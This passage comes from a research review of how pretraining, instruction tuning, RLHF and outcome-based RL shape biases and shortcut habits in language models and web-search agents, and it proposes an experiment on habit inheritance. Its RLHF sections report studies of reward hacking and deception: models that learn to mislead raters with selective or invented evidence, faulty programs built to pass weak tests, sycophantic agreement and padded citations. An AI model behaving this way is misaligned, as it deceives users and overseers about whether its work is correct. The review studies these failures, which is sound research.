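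After this usual training, the two models had opposite biases on some tests. In one test, the models judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. T5 recognized valid arguments 50 percentage points more often when the conclusion was believable than when the argument was about made-up things, while OLMo recognized them 32 points less often. Swapping the datasets would show whether such a bias moves with the dataset or stays with the model.

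The researchers call this swap cross-tuning. They used three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which produced 12 models, and scored each model on 32 biases. For anchoring, one version of a question asks a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. It is positive if the model's answer shifts in the direction people's answers usually do.

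On valid arguments, the direction of the bias depended on the model, not on the dataset it had learned from. All six versions of OLMo had negative scores, and all six versions of T5 had positive ones.

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which models lay close together. One of their measures is the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

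Here a is a model's average distance to the other models in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score approaches 1 when the groups are far apart and is near 0 when they are thoroughly mixed. The researchers calculated it from the 32 bias scores and again from 6,000 more detailed scores covering 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases.

| How the models were grouped | OLMo and T5, 32 scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, 6,000 scores |
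|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By an algorithm that sees only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by pretrained model beat grouping by dataset every time, and it did at least as well as an algorithm that could form any two groups. The instruction data still had some influence, since grouping by dataset also did better than chance on the detailed scores for OLMo and T5.

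The last column covers six models that other developers released. Three started from Llama 2 and three from Mistral, and each was then trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The result points the same way, but six models provide little statistical support. They can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by pretrained model would come out best by chance one time in ten.

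### What cross-tuning leaves open

The silhouette scores are low even for grouping by pretraining, which scored higher. In the 32-score comparison, models with the same pretraining were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4 percent for models that shared a dataset. Chance also had a large effect on some biases. The three versions of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

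OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so "pretraining" here means everything about a model before instruction tuning. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a limited set of added weights, which may have reduced the influence of the instruction data. The Llama 2 and Mistral models avoid this problem because their developers trained all the weights.

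A bigger problem is that nobody designed Flan and Tulu-2 to differ in bias. If both contain about the same amount of some bias, swapping one for the other can't change how biased the model is, even if it copies its data faithfully. The experiment measures how much the effects of these two datasets happen to differ, which is weak evidence of how much a dataset could matter. When researchers varied one habit on purpose, as in the robot experiments and the study that taught models to test opposites, the demonstrations made a large difference.

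The 32 biases also have little to do with how an agent searches. They include neither satisficing nor a preference for the top of a list. They include confirmation bias, but its average score was between −0.07 and 0.04 for all four combinations of model and dataset, which the researchers count as indistinguishable from zero. The same is true of escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing plan. The experiment can't show where a bias came from if the models barely had it. Both main models are also small and old.

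### How tuning can strengthen a bias it did not create

An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), reported that instruction tuning often makes biases stronger. One of its tests offers a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. People tend to take the certain amount. But if the chances are 25 percent for the $3,000 and 20 percent for the $4,000, they tend to prefer the larger prize. A pretrained Mistral model scored 0.03 for this certainty effect, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.29. Instruction tuning also raised T5's bias on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50. The only score that fell in the main comparison was T5's on a test of whether adding an inferior third product steers the choice toward the more expensive of the other two.

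This finding is compatible with the cross-tuning results because the earlier study compares models before and after tuning, while cross-tuning compares finished models with each other. Suppose pretraining gives one model a slight tendency toward anchoring and another a slight tendency toward stereotyping, and tuning on any instruction data makes each tendency five times stronger. Tuning would then cause most of the measured bias, but which bias each model showed would still depend on its pretraining.

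Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on valid arguments, about the same as T5, and the difference appeared only after tuning. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining had left a latent bias that the tests of the pretrained models didn't detect. Those tests may also not have been sensitive enough. When choosing between products, the pretrained GPT-3 model picked the last option almost every time, which left little room for any other bias to affect its choices.

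Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how models abandon a correct answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B," and found a mechanism that fits this account. The effect depends largely on a few attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. In three of the five models they examined this way, resetting eight heads to their state without the cue reversed 69 to 92 percent of the changed answers. Copying the pretrained model's weights for such heads into the tuned model barely changed how often it followed cues, so tuning had not built the habit into those weights.

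After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, a pretrained Llama model began to follow cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even training on 200 examples of code had roughly this effect.

An agent could start taking a shortcut after training on demonstrations that don't contain it, because the training taught it to act as an assistant. If the demonstrations did happen to contain the shortcut, comparing the agent with the model before this training would make it look as if the agent had learned the shortcut from the demonstrators.

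Prompt format can also distort the comparison between pretrained and tuned models. Gupta and colleagues compared six pretrained models with their tuned versions. In chat format, four of the pretrained models answered almost no questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, the pretrained models often followed cues, and tuning significantly lowered the rate in four of the six. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow such cues. A difference in prompt format might explain the disagreement.

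Pretraining and tuning may also produce different kinds of bias. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B after each stage of its training. They asked it 30 times to make an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and then posed the same choice in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They count an answer as a bias if it makes up more than 65 percent of the direct replies. They then multiply that share by the share of scenarios that produce the same answer, and call the bias deep if the product exceeds 0.40 and shallow otherwise.

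After pretraining, the model had deep biases on 9.8 percent of 4,442 questions and shallow ones on 8.0 percent. By the end of training, the deep share had risen to 12.6 percent and the shallow share to 38.9 percent. So most of the deep bias was already there after pretraining, and later training mainly added biases that depended on the wording. When asked for a random number, the pretrained model always said 1, but the instruction-tuned model usually said 42. Its training data includes a request for a random number with 42 as the answer. Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of biases to a single example like this.

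They also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. The better evidence for this is that a rewritten system prompt cut deep biases by 15 percent and shallow ones by 23 percent. They rely instead on extra training with varied answers, which cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But shallow biases were more common to begin with, so both kinds fell by about two-fifths of their starting rate.

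Traces of pretraining also persist in reward models, which developers use to score answers. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), differences between reward models built on different pretrained models narrowed during preference training but didn't disappear.

### Position bias without any people

An untrained network can already resemble people, as Chowdhury's experiment with random weights showed. Wu and colleagues' argument about causal masking explains why, and three tokens are enough to follow it. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the third token takes a third of its information from each of the three. In the second layer it does the same, but the second token now consists half of the first token, and the third token consists one-third of it. The first token's total share is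 therefore

1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

or 61 percent. The second token's share is 28 percent and the third's is 11. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, agree with Chowdhury that residual connections partly offset this advantage.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list. The items were random vectors and the correct one was equally likely to be in any position, so the data contained no human habits and no reason to favor any position. Even so, adding layers biased the networks toward earlier items.

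Training data can also add a preference for certain positions. When the correct item appeared only at the beginning or end during training, networks that were given position information did well at both ends and worse in the middle. People recalling a list show a similar curve. *Lost in the Middle* suggests that people and models may both develop this curve by adapting to a mix of short-term and long-term demands on memory. If so, they would resemble each other because they solved a similar problem, without either copying the other.

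Position bias can be much weaker in larger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer among four options and measured the gap between a model's best and worst positions. The gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected by position when it reasoned at length before answering.

But adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples favored certain positions. If so, a few demonstrations in a prompt can create a position bias in a model that had almost none.

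### The same totals for different reasons

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people, and agents running on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. They weren't told the odds, but after each choice they saw the results of both options. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point nine times out of ten and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose B 71 percent of the time, and the models chose it between 74 and 90 percent of the time. Both seemed to give too little weight to the rare loss.

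The models and people chose quite differently from one round to the next. Across four such tasks, the models picked whichever option had just paid more in 78 to 91 percent of rounds, compared with 67 percent for people. A player who always follows this rule will choose B about 90 percent of the time, because B usually pays more, and will appear to neglect rare losses without having considered them. After a loss, the models avoided B for one round and then mostly went back to it.

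People were most willing to choose B three rounds after a loss, and then gradually became more cautious. Those who had just chosen A were also more likely to switch to B after seeing B lose 10 points (58 percent) than after seeing it gain 1 (48 percent). Horowitz and Plonsky describe this as surprise triggering change. None of the models showed this pattern.

Both models are small and old, and nothing indicates that they were trained on recordings of this game. But the result suggests that researchers looking for inherited habits should check whether an agent takes a shortcut in the same situations as its demonstrators, such as after a failed search or near the end of a long task, as well as how often it does so. Cloning rewards a match at every step, so a good clone of these players would also switch after surprises. An agent that opens the top link as often as its demonstrators might do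 so for a different reason, and the overall rate wouldn't reveal it.

### The missing experiment

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) may be the closest existing tool-use study to this question. It trained search agents on trajectories that showed four good habits, including checking information across sources, and then applied RL. The trajectories helped even when they ended in a wrong answer, which suggests that the habits themselves were useful. But that comparison varied whether the answers were correct and kept the habits the same. To test whether agents inherit habits from demonstrations, a study needs to vary the habits and keep correctness the same.

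Such a test could focus on the habit of opening the top search result without reading the others. Two workers would answer each of 1,000 questions, one after opening the top link immediately and the other after reading every summary. Researchers would assign these instructions at random and have each worker follow both equally often, so that differences in skill wouldn't be mistaken for effects of the habit. The search results would appear in random order, and each summary would stay hidden until the worker pointed at it, so that the recording would show which ones were read. At WebGPT's pace of 15 minutes per demonstration, the 2,000 demonstrations would take about 500 hours. Training would use only questions that both workers answered correctly.

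Careful recordings will be longer, and the extra length might affect the agent, so a third training set could contain the hasty recordings padded with actions that reveal nothing, such as scrolling down a page and back up. A fourth could contain only tasks without search results, such as filling in forms. Agents trained on it would show what the pretrained model does once it can operate a browser. Gupta and colleagues' result makes this comparison necessary.

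The researchers would train two pretrained models on each set, as in cross-tuning, and repeat every combination with several seeds. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between two sets is σ√(2/n) with n seeds each. With a σ of 10 percentage points, three seeds give a standard error of 8.2 points and ten seeds give 4.5. The researchers could easily miss a real difference of 15 points with three seeds, but it would be fairly clear with ten. More test questions wouldn't solve this, because they don't reduce the variation between seeds.

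The share of the habit that passes to the agent is

T = (A_hasty − A_careful) / (D_hasty − D_careful)

where D is how often the demonstrators in each set opened the top link unread, and A is how often the agents trained on that set do. Suppose the demonstrators did it 80 and 20 percent of the time. If one pretrained model yields agents that do it 60 and 30 percent of the time, and the other yields 80 and 50 percent, then T is 0.5 for both. The demonstrations account for a difference of 30 points and the choice of pretrained model for 20, so both sources matter. Mixing the hasty and careful recordings in different proportions, as the robot study did with detours, would show whether the habit grows steadily or appears only once most demonstrators have it.

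The agents should face new questions, with measurements at each step of the search:

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Writing a query | Whether it contains an answer that the user suggested |
| Choosing a link | Its position in a shuffled list, and how many summaries the agent read first |
| Reading | Whether the agent opens a second source when the first contains a planted error |
| Stopping | How many steps remain, and whether the agent has found the evidence it needs |

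The recordings are designed to differ only in link choice, so the other measurements would show whether training on one shortcut encourages others. Some tests should use a search page that looks different from the one in the recordings, since a habit might depend on a familiar layout just as shallow biases depend on wording. The researchers should test each agent at both a low temperature and a temperature of 1, before any preference training or RL.

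If the hasty and careful agents behaved alike, the training might have been too weak to pass on any habit. To check for this, the workers could add a harmless quirk to half of the recordings in each set, such as scrolling to the bottom of a page before quoting from it. A small icon on the page would signal when to do this. If agents learned the quirk but not the shortcut, that would be good evidence that this particular shortcut is hard to inherit.

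## What training on human preferences does to these habits

Preference training may weaken or strengthen a shortcut that an agent picked up from demonstrations. The people who compare the agent's outputs usually see the finished answer and its citations but not the search behind them. If the agent skips a check and the answer still looks good, their choices won't discourage it from skipping the check again.

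### How choices become a score

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula assumes that a person's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each answer. The model learns from the choices without the reasons for them, so picking A for its length has the same effect as picking it for its accuracy.

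Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n attempts, uses the scores without changing the agent. RL changes the policy itself. In WebGPT's RL stage, the quantity to maximize was

r(question, quotes, answer) − 0.02 × Σₜ log [π(aₜ | oₜ) / π_clone(aₜ | oₜ)]

where π is the new policy and π_clone is the cloned one. The second term is the penalty for departing from the clone. Suppose the clone opens a second source 5 percent of the time and RL raises this to 50 percent. Each time the agent does it, the penalty is 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05 points. An answer has to improve only slightly to make up for that, but the improvement has to be one that raters would notice.

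### What WebGPT's raters saw

Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers, each taking around ten minutes, and trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of them. The contractors read the question, then each answer with its quotes, and judged whether a reliable quote or common knowledge supported each claim. They didn't have to do their own research, because Nakano and colleagues thought this would be difficult and subjective. When researchers did the same comparisons, they agreed with the contractors 74 percent of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

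The full procedure also had contractors rate how trustworthy each source was and label how well each claim was supported. Contractors could skip most of this nine times out of ten, and the reward model learned only from their final choice. Training it to predict the other ratings as well didn't make it noticeably more accurate.

This procedure can reveal that a quote doesn't support a claim, but not that another page contradicts the quote. If WebGPT found a respectable-looking page with the tongue map, quoted it accurately and stopped, a rater who didn't know the map was wrong could reasonably mark the answer as supported. The reward model also received only the question, the quotes and the answer.

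The quotes show part of the search, since each comes with a page title and a website. But a list of sources can look more thorough than the answer is. Nakano and colleagues picked the question about "bad" words at random and printed their best system's answer to it. The answer lists five quotes from three websites, but its text cites only two of the quotes, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page.

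### What the comparisons improved

People preferred the best of 64 answers to the plain clone's 68 percent of the time. They preferred the RL model's answer to the clone's 58 percent of the time, and combining RL with best-of-n added little. The best-of-64 system beat the demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A perfect imitator should win about 50 percent of the time, although Nakano and colleagues note that an imitator less noisy than the demonstrators might do better, as the chess models did.

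These are large gains for the effort involved. By the formula, a 68 percent preference corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the clone's score by about 0.13 points, so if that trend had continued, achieving the same improvement with demonstrations alone would have taken more than 50 times as many.

Attractive citations probably don't fully explain the improvement. In a separate test, Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and asked new contractors to check doubtful claims with a search engine. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answer to the top-voted Reddit answer 69 percent of the time. However, many Reddit answers take little effort to write, and this test didn't include the plain clone.

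Best-of-64 can select a better search as well as better writing, because the agent browses separately on each attempt. Nakano and colleagues suggest this as one reason it beat RL. Their RL stage concentrated on writing, with the agent producing 16 answers from the same quotes for each browsing session, because the answering step explained slightly more of the variation in scores than all the browsing steps combined. RL at least gave the agent no incentive to finish quickly, since it didn't discount later rewards.

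None of these results shows what happened to the cloned habits. Nakano and colleagues compared answers rather than searches, so the preferred answers could have come from more thorough research, luckier research or clearer writing.

### One careful attempt in twenty

Suppose an agent checks a second source in 5 percent of its attempts. The chance that a batch of 64 attempts includes at least one with a check is 96 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). But if checking doesn't affect the score, the highest-scoring attempt will be one with a check only 5 percent of the time.

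If scores follow a bell curve and checking raises them by one standard deviation, the winner is a careful attempt about 29 percent of the time. If checking instead lowers the score by half a standard deviation, perhaps because the agent finds conflicting evidence and writes a less confident answer, the figure drops to about 1.5 percent. If only one attempt in a thousand is careful, 94 percent of batches contain no careful attempt for raters to choose, however much they would have liked one.

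RL has the same limitation as best-of-n sampling, because it can reinforce only what the agent sometimes does. But RL updates the agent repeatedly, which can make a rare habit common if that habit raises the score, while best-of-n draws each batch from the same model cloned from demonstrations.

Raters can also reward an agent for cherry-picking references. Nakano and colleagues saw an early sign of this in the agent's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

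### Agreement and citations

Raters also take shortcuts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements and found that raters reread an answer in only about half of comparisons and rarely went back to the question. Raters may also favor an answer because it agrees with the user or looks well sourced.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons of chat answers. GPT-4 labeled how each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the rater. Raters favored truthful answers, but agreement with the user's views was also among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

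"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when an explanation was included, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45 percent of the time. An agent trained with such a reward model may therefore earn little reward for checking a fact if it states the result without explaining it.

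Training on such scores doesn't always make a model more agreeable. When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model for best-of-n selection, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often, but Claude 2 repeated them more often over the course of its RL training. The two tests started from different models, so the difference in method may not fully explain the different results.

Agreement is also often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points on Chatbot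 Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study people's differing values. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

The bias therefore depends heavily on who the raters are, what they rate and what instructions they get. Ratings like Chatbot Arena's could have taught some agents to put a user's mistaken suggestion into their search queries, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. But these datasets measure agreement in answers, and nobody has traced that agreement from the datasets to an agent's searches.

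*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. In about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. In their statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

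Those figures are correlations, and an answer with many citations could be better in other ways. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) varied the citations directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* and found that people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

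Experts seem more demanding about citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. These researchers differed from Search Arena's raters in both expertise and access to sources, so it is unclear which difference made them more demanding.

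People can prefer a wider search when it is visible in the answer. In Search Arena, a version of Perplexity's sonar-pro with more room for search results won 63.9 percent of its comparisons, while a version with less room won 57.6 percent. A similar difference in settings had no significant effect for GPT-4o.

A rater's shortcut can lead the agent to a different one. A rater who counts citations without opening them rewards the agent for adding citations, rather than showing it how to search. The agent can add them by reading more pages or by citing pages that don't support its claims. The second habit would be an adaptation to the raters, and could appear even if no demonstrator had it.

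### Getting better at looking right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF. The last column covers cases where the model was wrong both before and after.

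| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the questions, they became better at supporting wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The evaluators had to skim, because they had three minutes per question and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read.

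The programming result shows most directly how raters' satisficing can set an agent's standard. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After RL, the model's faulty programs could pass all the tests evaluators wrote, whereas its earlier faulty programs typically failed the first one. The programs written after RL were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

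RL doesn't always have this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had tighter time limits than WebGPT's. But a research agent's sources can run to hundreds of pages, and even a patient rater won't read them in full.

### Rating the search

An obvious remedy is to let raters judge the search as well as the answer, but this is still not standard practice. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a 2026 paper on training research agents, 16 annotators compared finished reports side by side, with their citations but without the searches. Outsiders often can't rate the search. *DailyReport* (2026) omits search counts for some commercial research agents because those agents don't reveal their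 queries or the pages they visited.

The time people need to review an agent's work may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *AutoLibra* (2025), annotators took less than five minutes to read an agent's trajectory and comment on it, about half as long as a WebGPT comparison. Reviewing long research tasks would presumably take longer.

Getting useful ratings is harder. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a website where 17 people compared reports from three agents and could also approve or reject individual steps. GPT Researcher's reports ranked highest, but its steps had a 75 percent approval rate, compared with about 90 percent for the other two agents. The paper attributes this to GPT Researcher's brief, abstract descriptions of its steps. If so, the raters were partly judging the descriptions, which RL could improve without improving the search.

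Raters can also miss a shortcut if they are asked the wrong question. In *BrowserArena* (2025), users marked whether a web agent carried out each step correctly, given that step's goal. If the goal is to open the first result, a hasty click on that result counts as correct. To catch the shortcut, a rater would have to judge whether opening the first result was a sensible choice.

Many recent projects have a language model score the search instead, and the scoring rule can create new shortcuts. *Search-R2* (2026) rewards searches only if the final answer is correct, so that an agent can't earn reward by collecting useful documents and ignoring the task:

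R = r_outcome × (1 + u/M)

Here M is the number of searches and u is the number the judge considers useful. An agent that answers correctly after one useful search earns a reward of 2. If it searches again to confirm the answer and the judge calls the second search redundant, the reward falls to 1.5. This rule could teach an agent to stop at the first acceptable page.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) gives no final reward if the agent answers before gathering any facts, which should discourage guessing. But its rewards for individual steps depend on finding new information, so confirming a known fact is not rewarded. A rule meant to encourage checking would have to reward independent confirmation.

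### Helping raters check

Developers can also give raters better tools. Hou and colleagues recommend clear criteria for judging citations, along with software that finds the relevant passage in each source. These would help raters spot citations that don't support a claim, but not a well-supported answer that leaves out contrary evidence, because that evidence isn't in the cited sources.

AI raters can do some of the checking. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI raters with fact-checking tools judged long factual answers more accurately than human raters did. Even without the tools, changing the prompt and the way replies were read raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63 to 78 percent. AI raters that can't open the sources may be less careful than people. Human raters penalized mismatched citations, but the four AI raters that Hou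 and colleagues tested showed no comparable penalty, and three of them favored longer answers.

Nakano and colleagues suggested debate, a method in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. A rater comparing answers about the tongue map would then see the page that debunks it, even if the agent that wrote an answer had stopped searching before finding that page.

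## What reinforcement learning on task outcomes does to these habits

When a program can check the answer, developers can reward the agent for succeeding instead of relying on raters, who reward answers that look right to them. Many recent search and coding agents learn largely this way. Because the reward depends only on the result, reinforcement learning can remove a cloned shortcut that causes failures, but it can also strengthen one that usually works or produce shortcuts that no demonstrator took.

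### How a result changes the policy

The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares the results. In the simplest version, called a policy-gradient update, the model's parameters move in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the task, yᵢ is one of the agent's G attempts, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of change in the agent's parameters that most increases the probability of that attempt. The update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Behavior cloning also raises log probabilities, but it gives every recorded action the same weight. RL can give an attempt a negative weight, so it can teach the agent to avoid a behavior.

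Suppose six of eight attempts at a question are correct and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The average is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are correct, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from them, even if seven attempts relied on the top link and the eighth compared three sources. In its summary of lessons from mathematics, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends choosing problems on which attempts have mixed results.

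The weight applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt becomes more likely, and a sensible check in a failed one becomes less likely. These errors tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) lists cross-validation among the steps that a single final score may fail to credit. The developers therefore train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going while it is under way.

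### The agent has to try the better behavior

If an agent compares sources in 1 percent of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 7.7 percent chance of including at least one comparison (1 − 0.99⁸). The agent can't learn from the other groups that comparing sources helps.

Large training runs partly make up for this. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 attempts at each of 256 questions before every update, or 4,096 in all. An agent with this habit would compare sources in about 41 of them. The signal would still be weak, because if comparing sources raises success from 70 to 80 percent, the advantage reaches twice its standard error only after at least 64 attempts that compare sources.

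A rare habit also grows slowly. When the agent has two ways of working, the average push toward the better one is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the agent already uses it. At 1 percent, the push is about 25 times weaker than at 50 percent. Demonstrations help set p at the start of RL, so they can influence what an agent learns even if the reward doesn't depend on them.

*EchoSpec* (2026) trains search agents not to accept a claim just because several documents repeat it. Before training, the agents rarely searched beyond the repeated claims, so RL would have had little checking to reinforce. The developers first created examples of checking by giving a model a note that named the chain of articles leading to the real evidence. They kept attempts that confirmed the answer in that evidence, and attempts that declined to answer after at least three searches when the evidence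 was missing. They then removed the note from these attempts and trained the agent on them.

Such a note could easily recreate the problem of the demonstrator who already knows the answer. The developers therefore rejected any attempt that searched for an article from the note unless the question or an earlier search result had already mentioned it, so the agent learned only from searches it could have thought of itself. The model that usually wrote these examples needed the note, because without it the model accepted the repeated claim 63 percent of the time when there were eight echoes.

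### The better behavior has to pay

A careful attempt must also earn more than a hasty one. Suppose comparing sources raises success from 70 to 80 percent but takes six more steps, each of which costs c. It pays only if

0.80 − 6c > 0.70

so any cost above about 0.017 per step favors the shortcut. RL would then discourage a habit that gives better answers.

Discounting later rewards, which may have shortened the WebShop agent's searches, can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. With a factor of 0.95 per step, the six extra steps reduce the value of an 80 percent success rate to 0.59, below the shortcut's 0.70. The shortcut has the higher value whenever the factor is below about 0.978.

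Developers have good reasons to penalize steps, since searches cost money and make users wait. But *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a uniform penalty can suppress necessary searches along with avoidable ones. For example, if searching cuts the reward for a correct answer by a tenth, an agent that can answer 70 percent of questions from memory gains from searching only if it raises success above about 78 percent. The paper's method instead reduces the reward only when the agent searches on a question it could answer without searching.

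Zheng and colleagues didn't penalize searches, although they allowed at most ten tool calls per attempt. They also tested the starting model ten times on each candidate question without search, and dropped the question if any response contained the answer. An agent could therefore get little reward by relying on memory.

The training questions also affect whether checking increases the agent's reward. If the first page is right 98 percent of the time, comparing sources can raise the success rate by at most two percentage points. If comparing takes six extra steps, it increases the reward only when the penalty per step is below 0.0033. An agent trained on such questions could learn to trust the first page and then apply the habit to questions where it is much less safe.

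Rewarding success doesn't necessarily encourage any particular careful habit either. In the hidden-rule experiments, thinking mode made models more successful even though they ran fewer tests that could disprove their guesses.

### Search agents that keep looking

DeepResearcher is a search agent that appears to have learned to check its answers through RL. Zheng and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and trained it on 80,000 questions with access to the live web. Three quarters of the questions came from datasets that require combining facts from several pages. They gave the model no browsing demonstrations, so any human search habits must have come from its earlier training. The reward was based on how many words the agent's answer shared with the correct one, with a penalty for bad formatting.

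During training, this score rose from about 0.38 to 0.55. The average number of tool calls rose for questions of every difficulty, and for the hardest ones it was still rising after 34 training steps. So RL lengthened this agent's searches, whereas it shortened the WebShop agent's.

There is much less evidence for cross-checking. Zheng and colleagues present four case studies of different behaviors, and in one of them the agent finds the correct answer with its first tool call, then makes more calls to verify it. They don't count how often the agent cross-checked, or how often the starting model already did. The rise in tool calls doesn't establish that cross-checking increased, because an agent might also search more to find missing facts or recover from bad queries.

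Another case study shows the agent admitting that it couldn't find an answer. The reward discouraged this, because a guess sometimes shares words with the correct answer and a refusal doesn't. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that existing scores don't account for such honesty.

DeepResearcher also has a human shortcut that its developers built in. A separate reading agent reads long pages from the beginning and can skip the rest if the first parts look irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues say this sequential reading mimics human behavior. A researcher who saw only the finished system might easily attribute the habit to training data.

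Later work on coding agents measured behavior more systematically. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared an agent before and after RL on 100 held-out software tasks, with three runs per task for each version. After RL, the agent reasoned more, used more tools and corrected itself more often, though it became more concise on a sizable minority of tasks.

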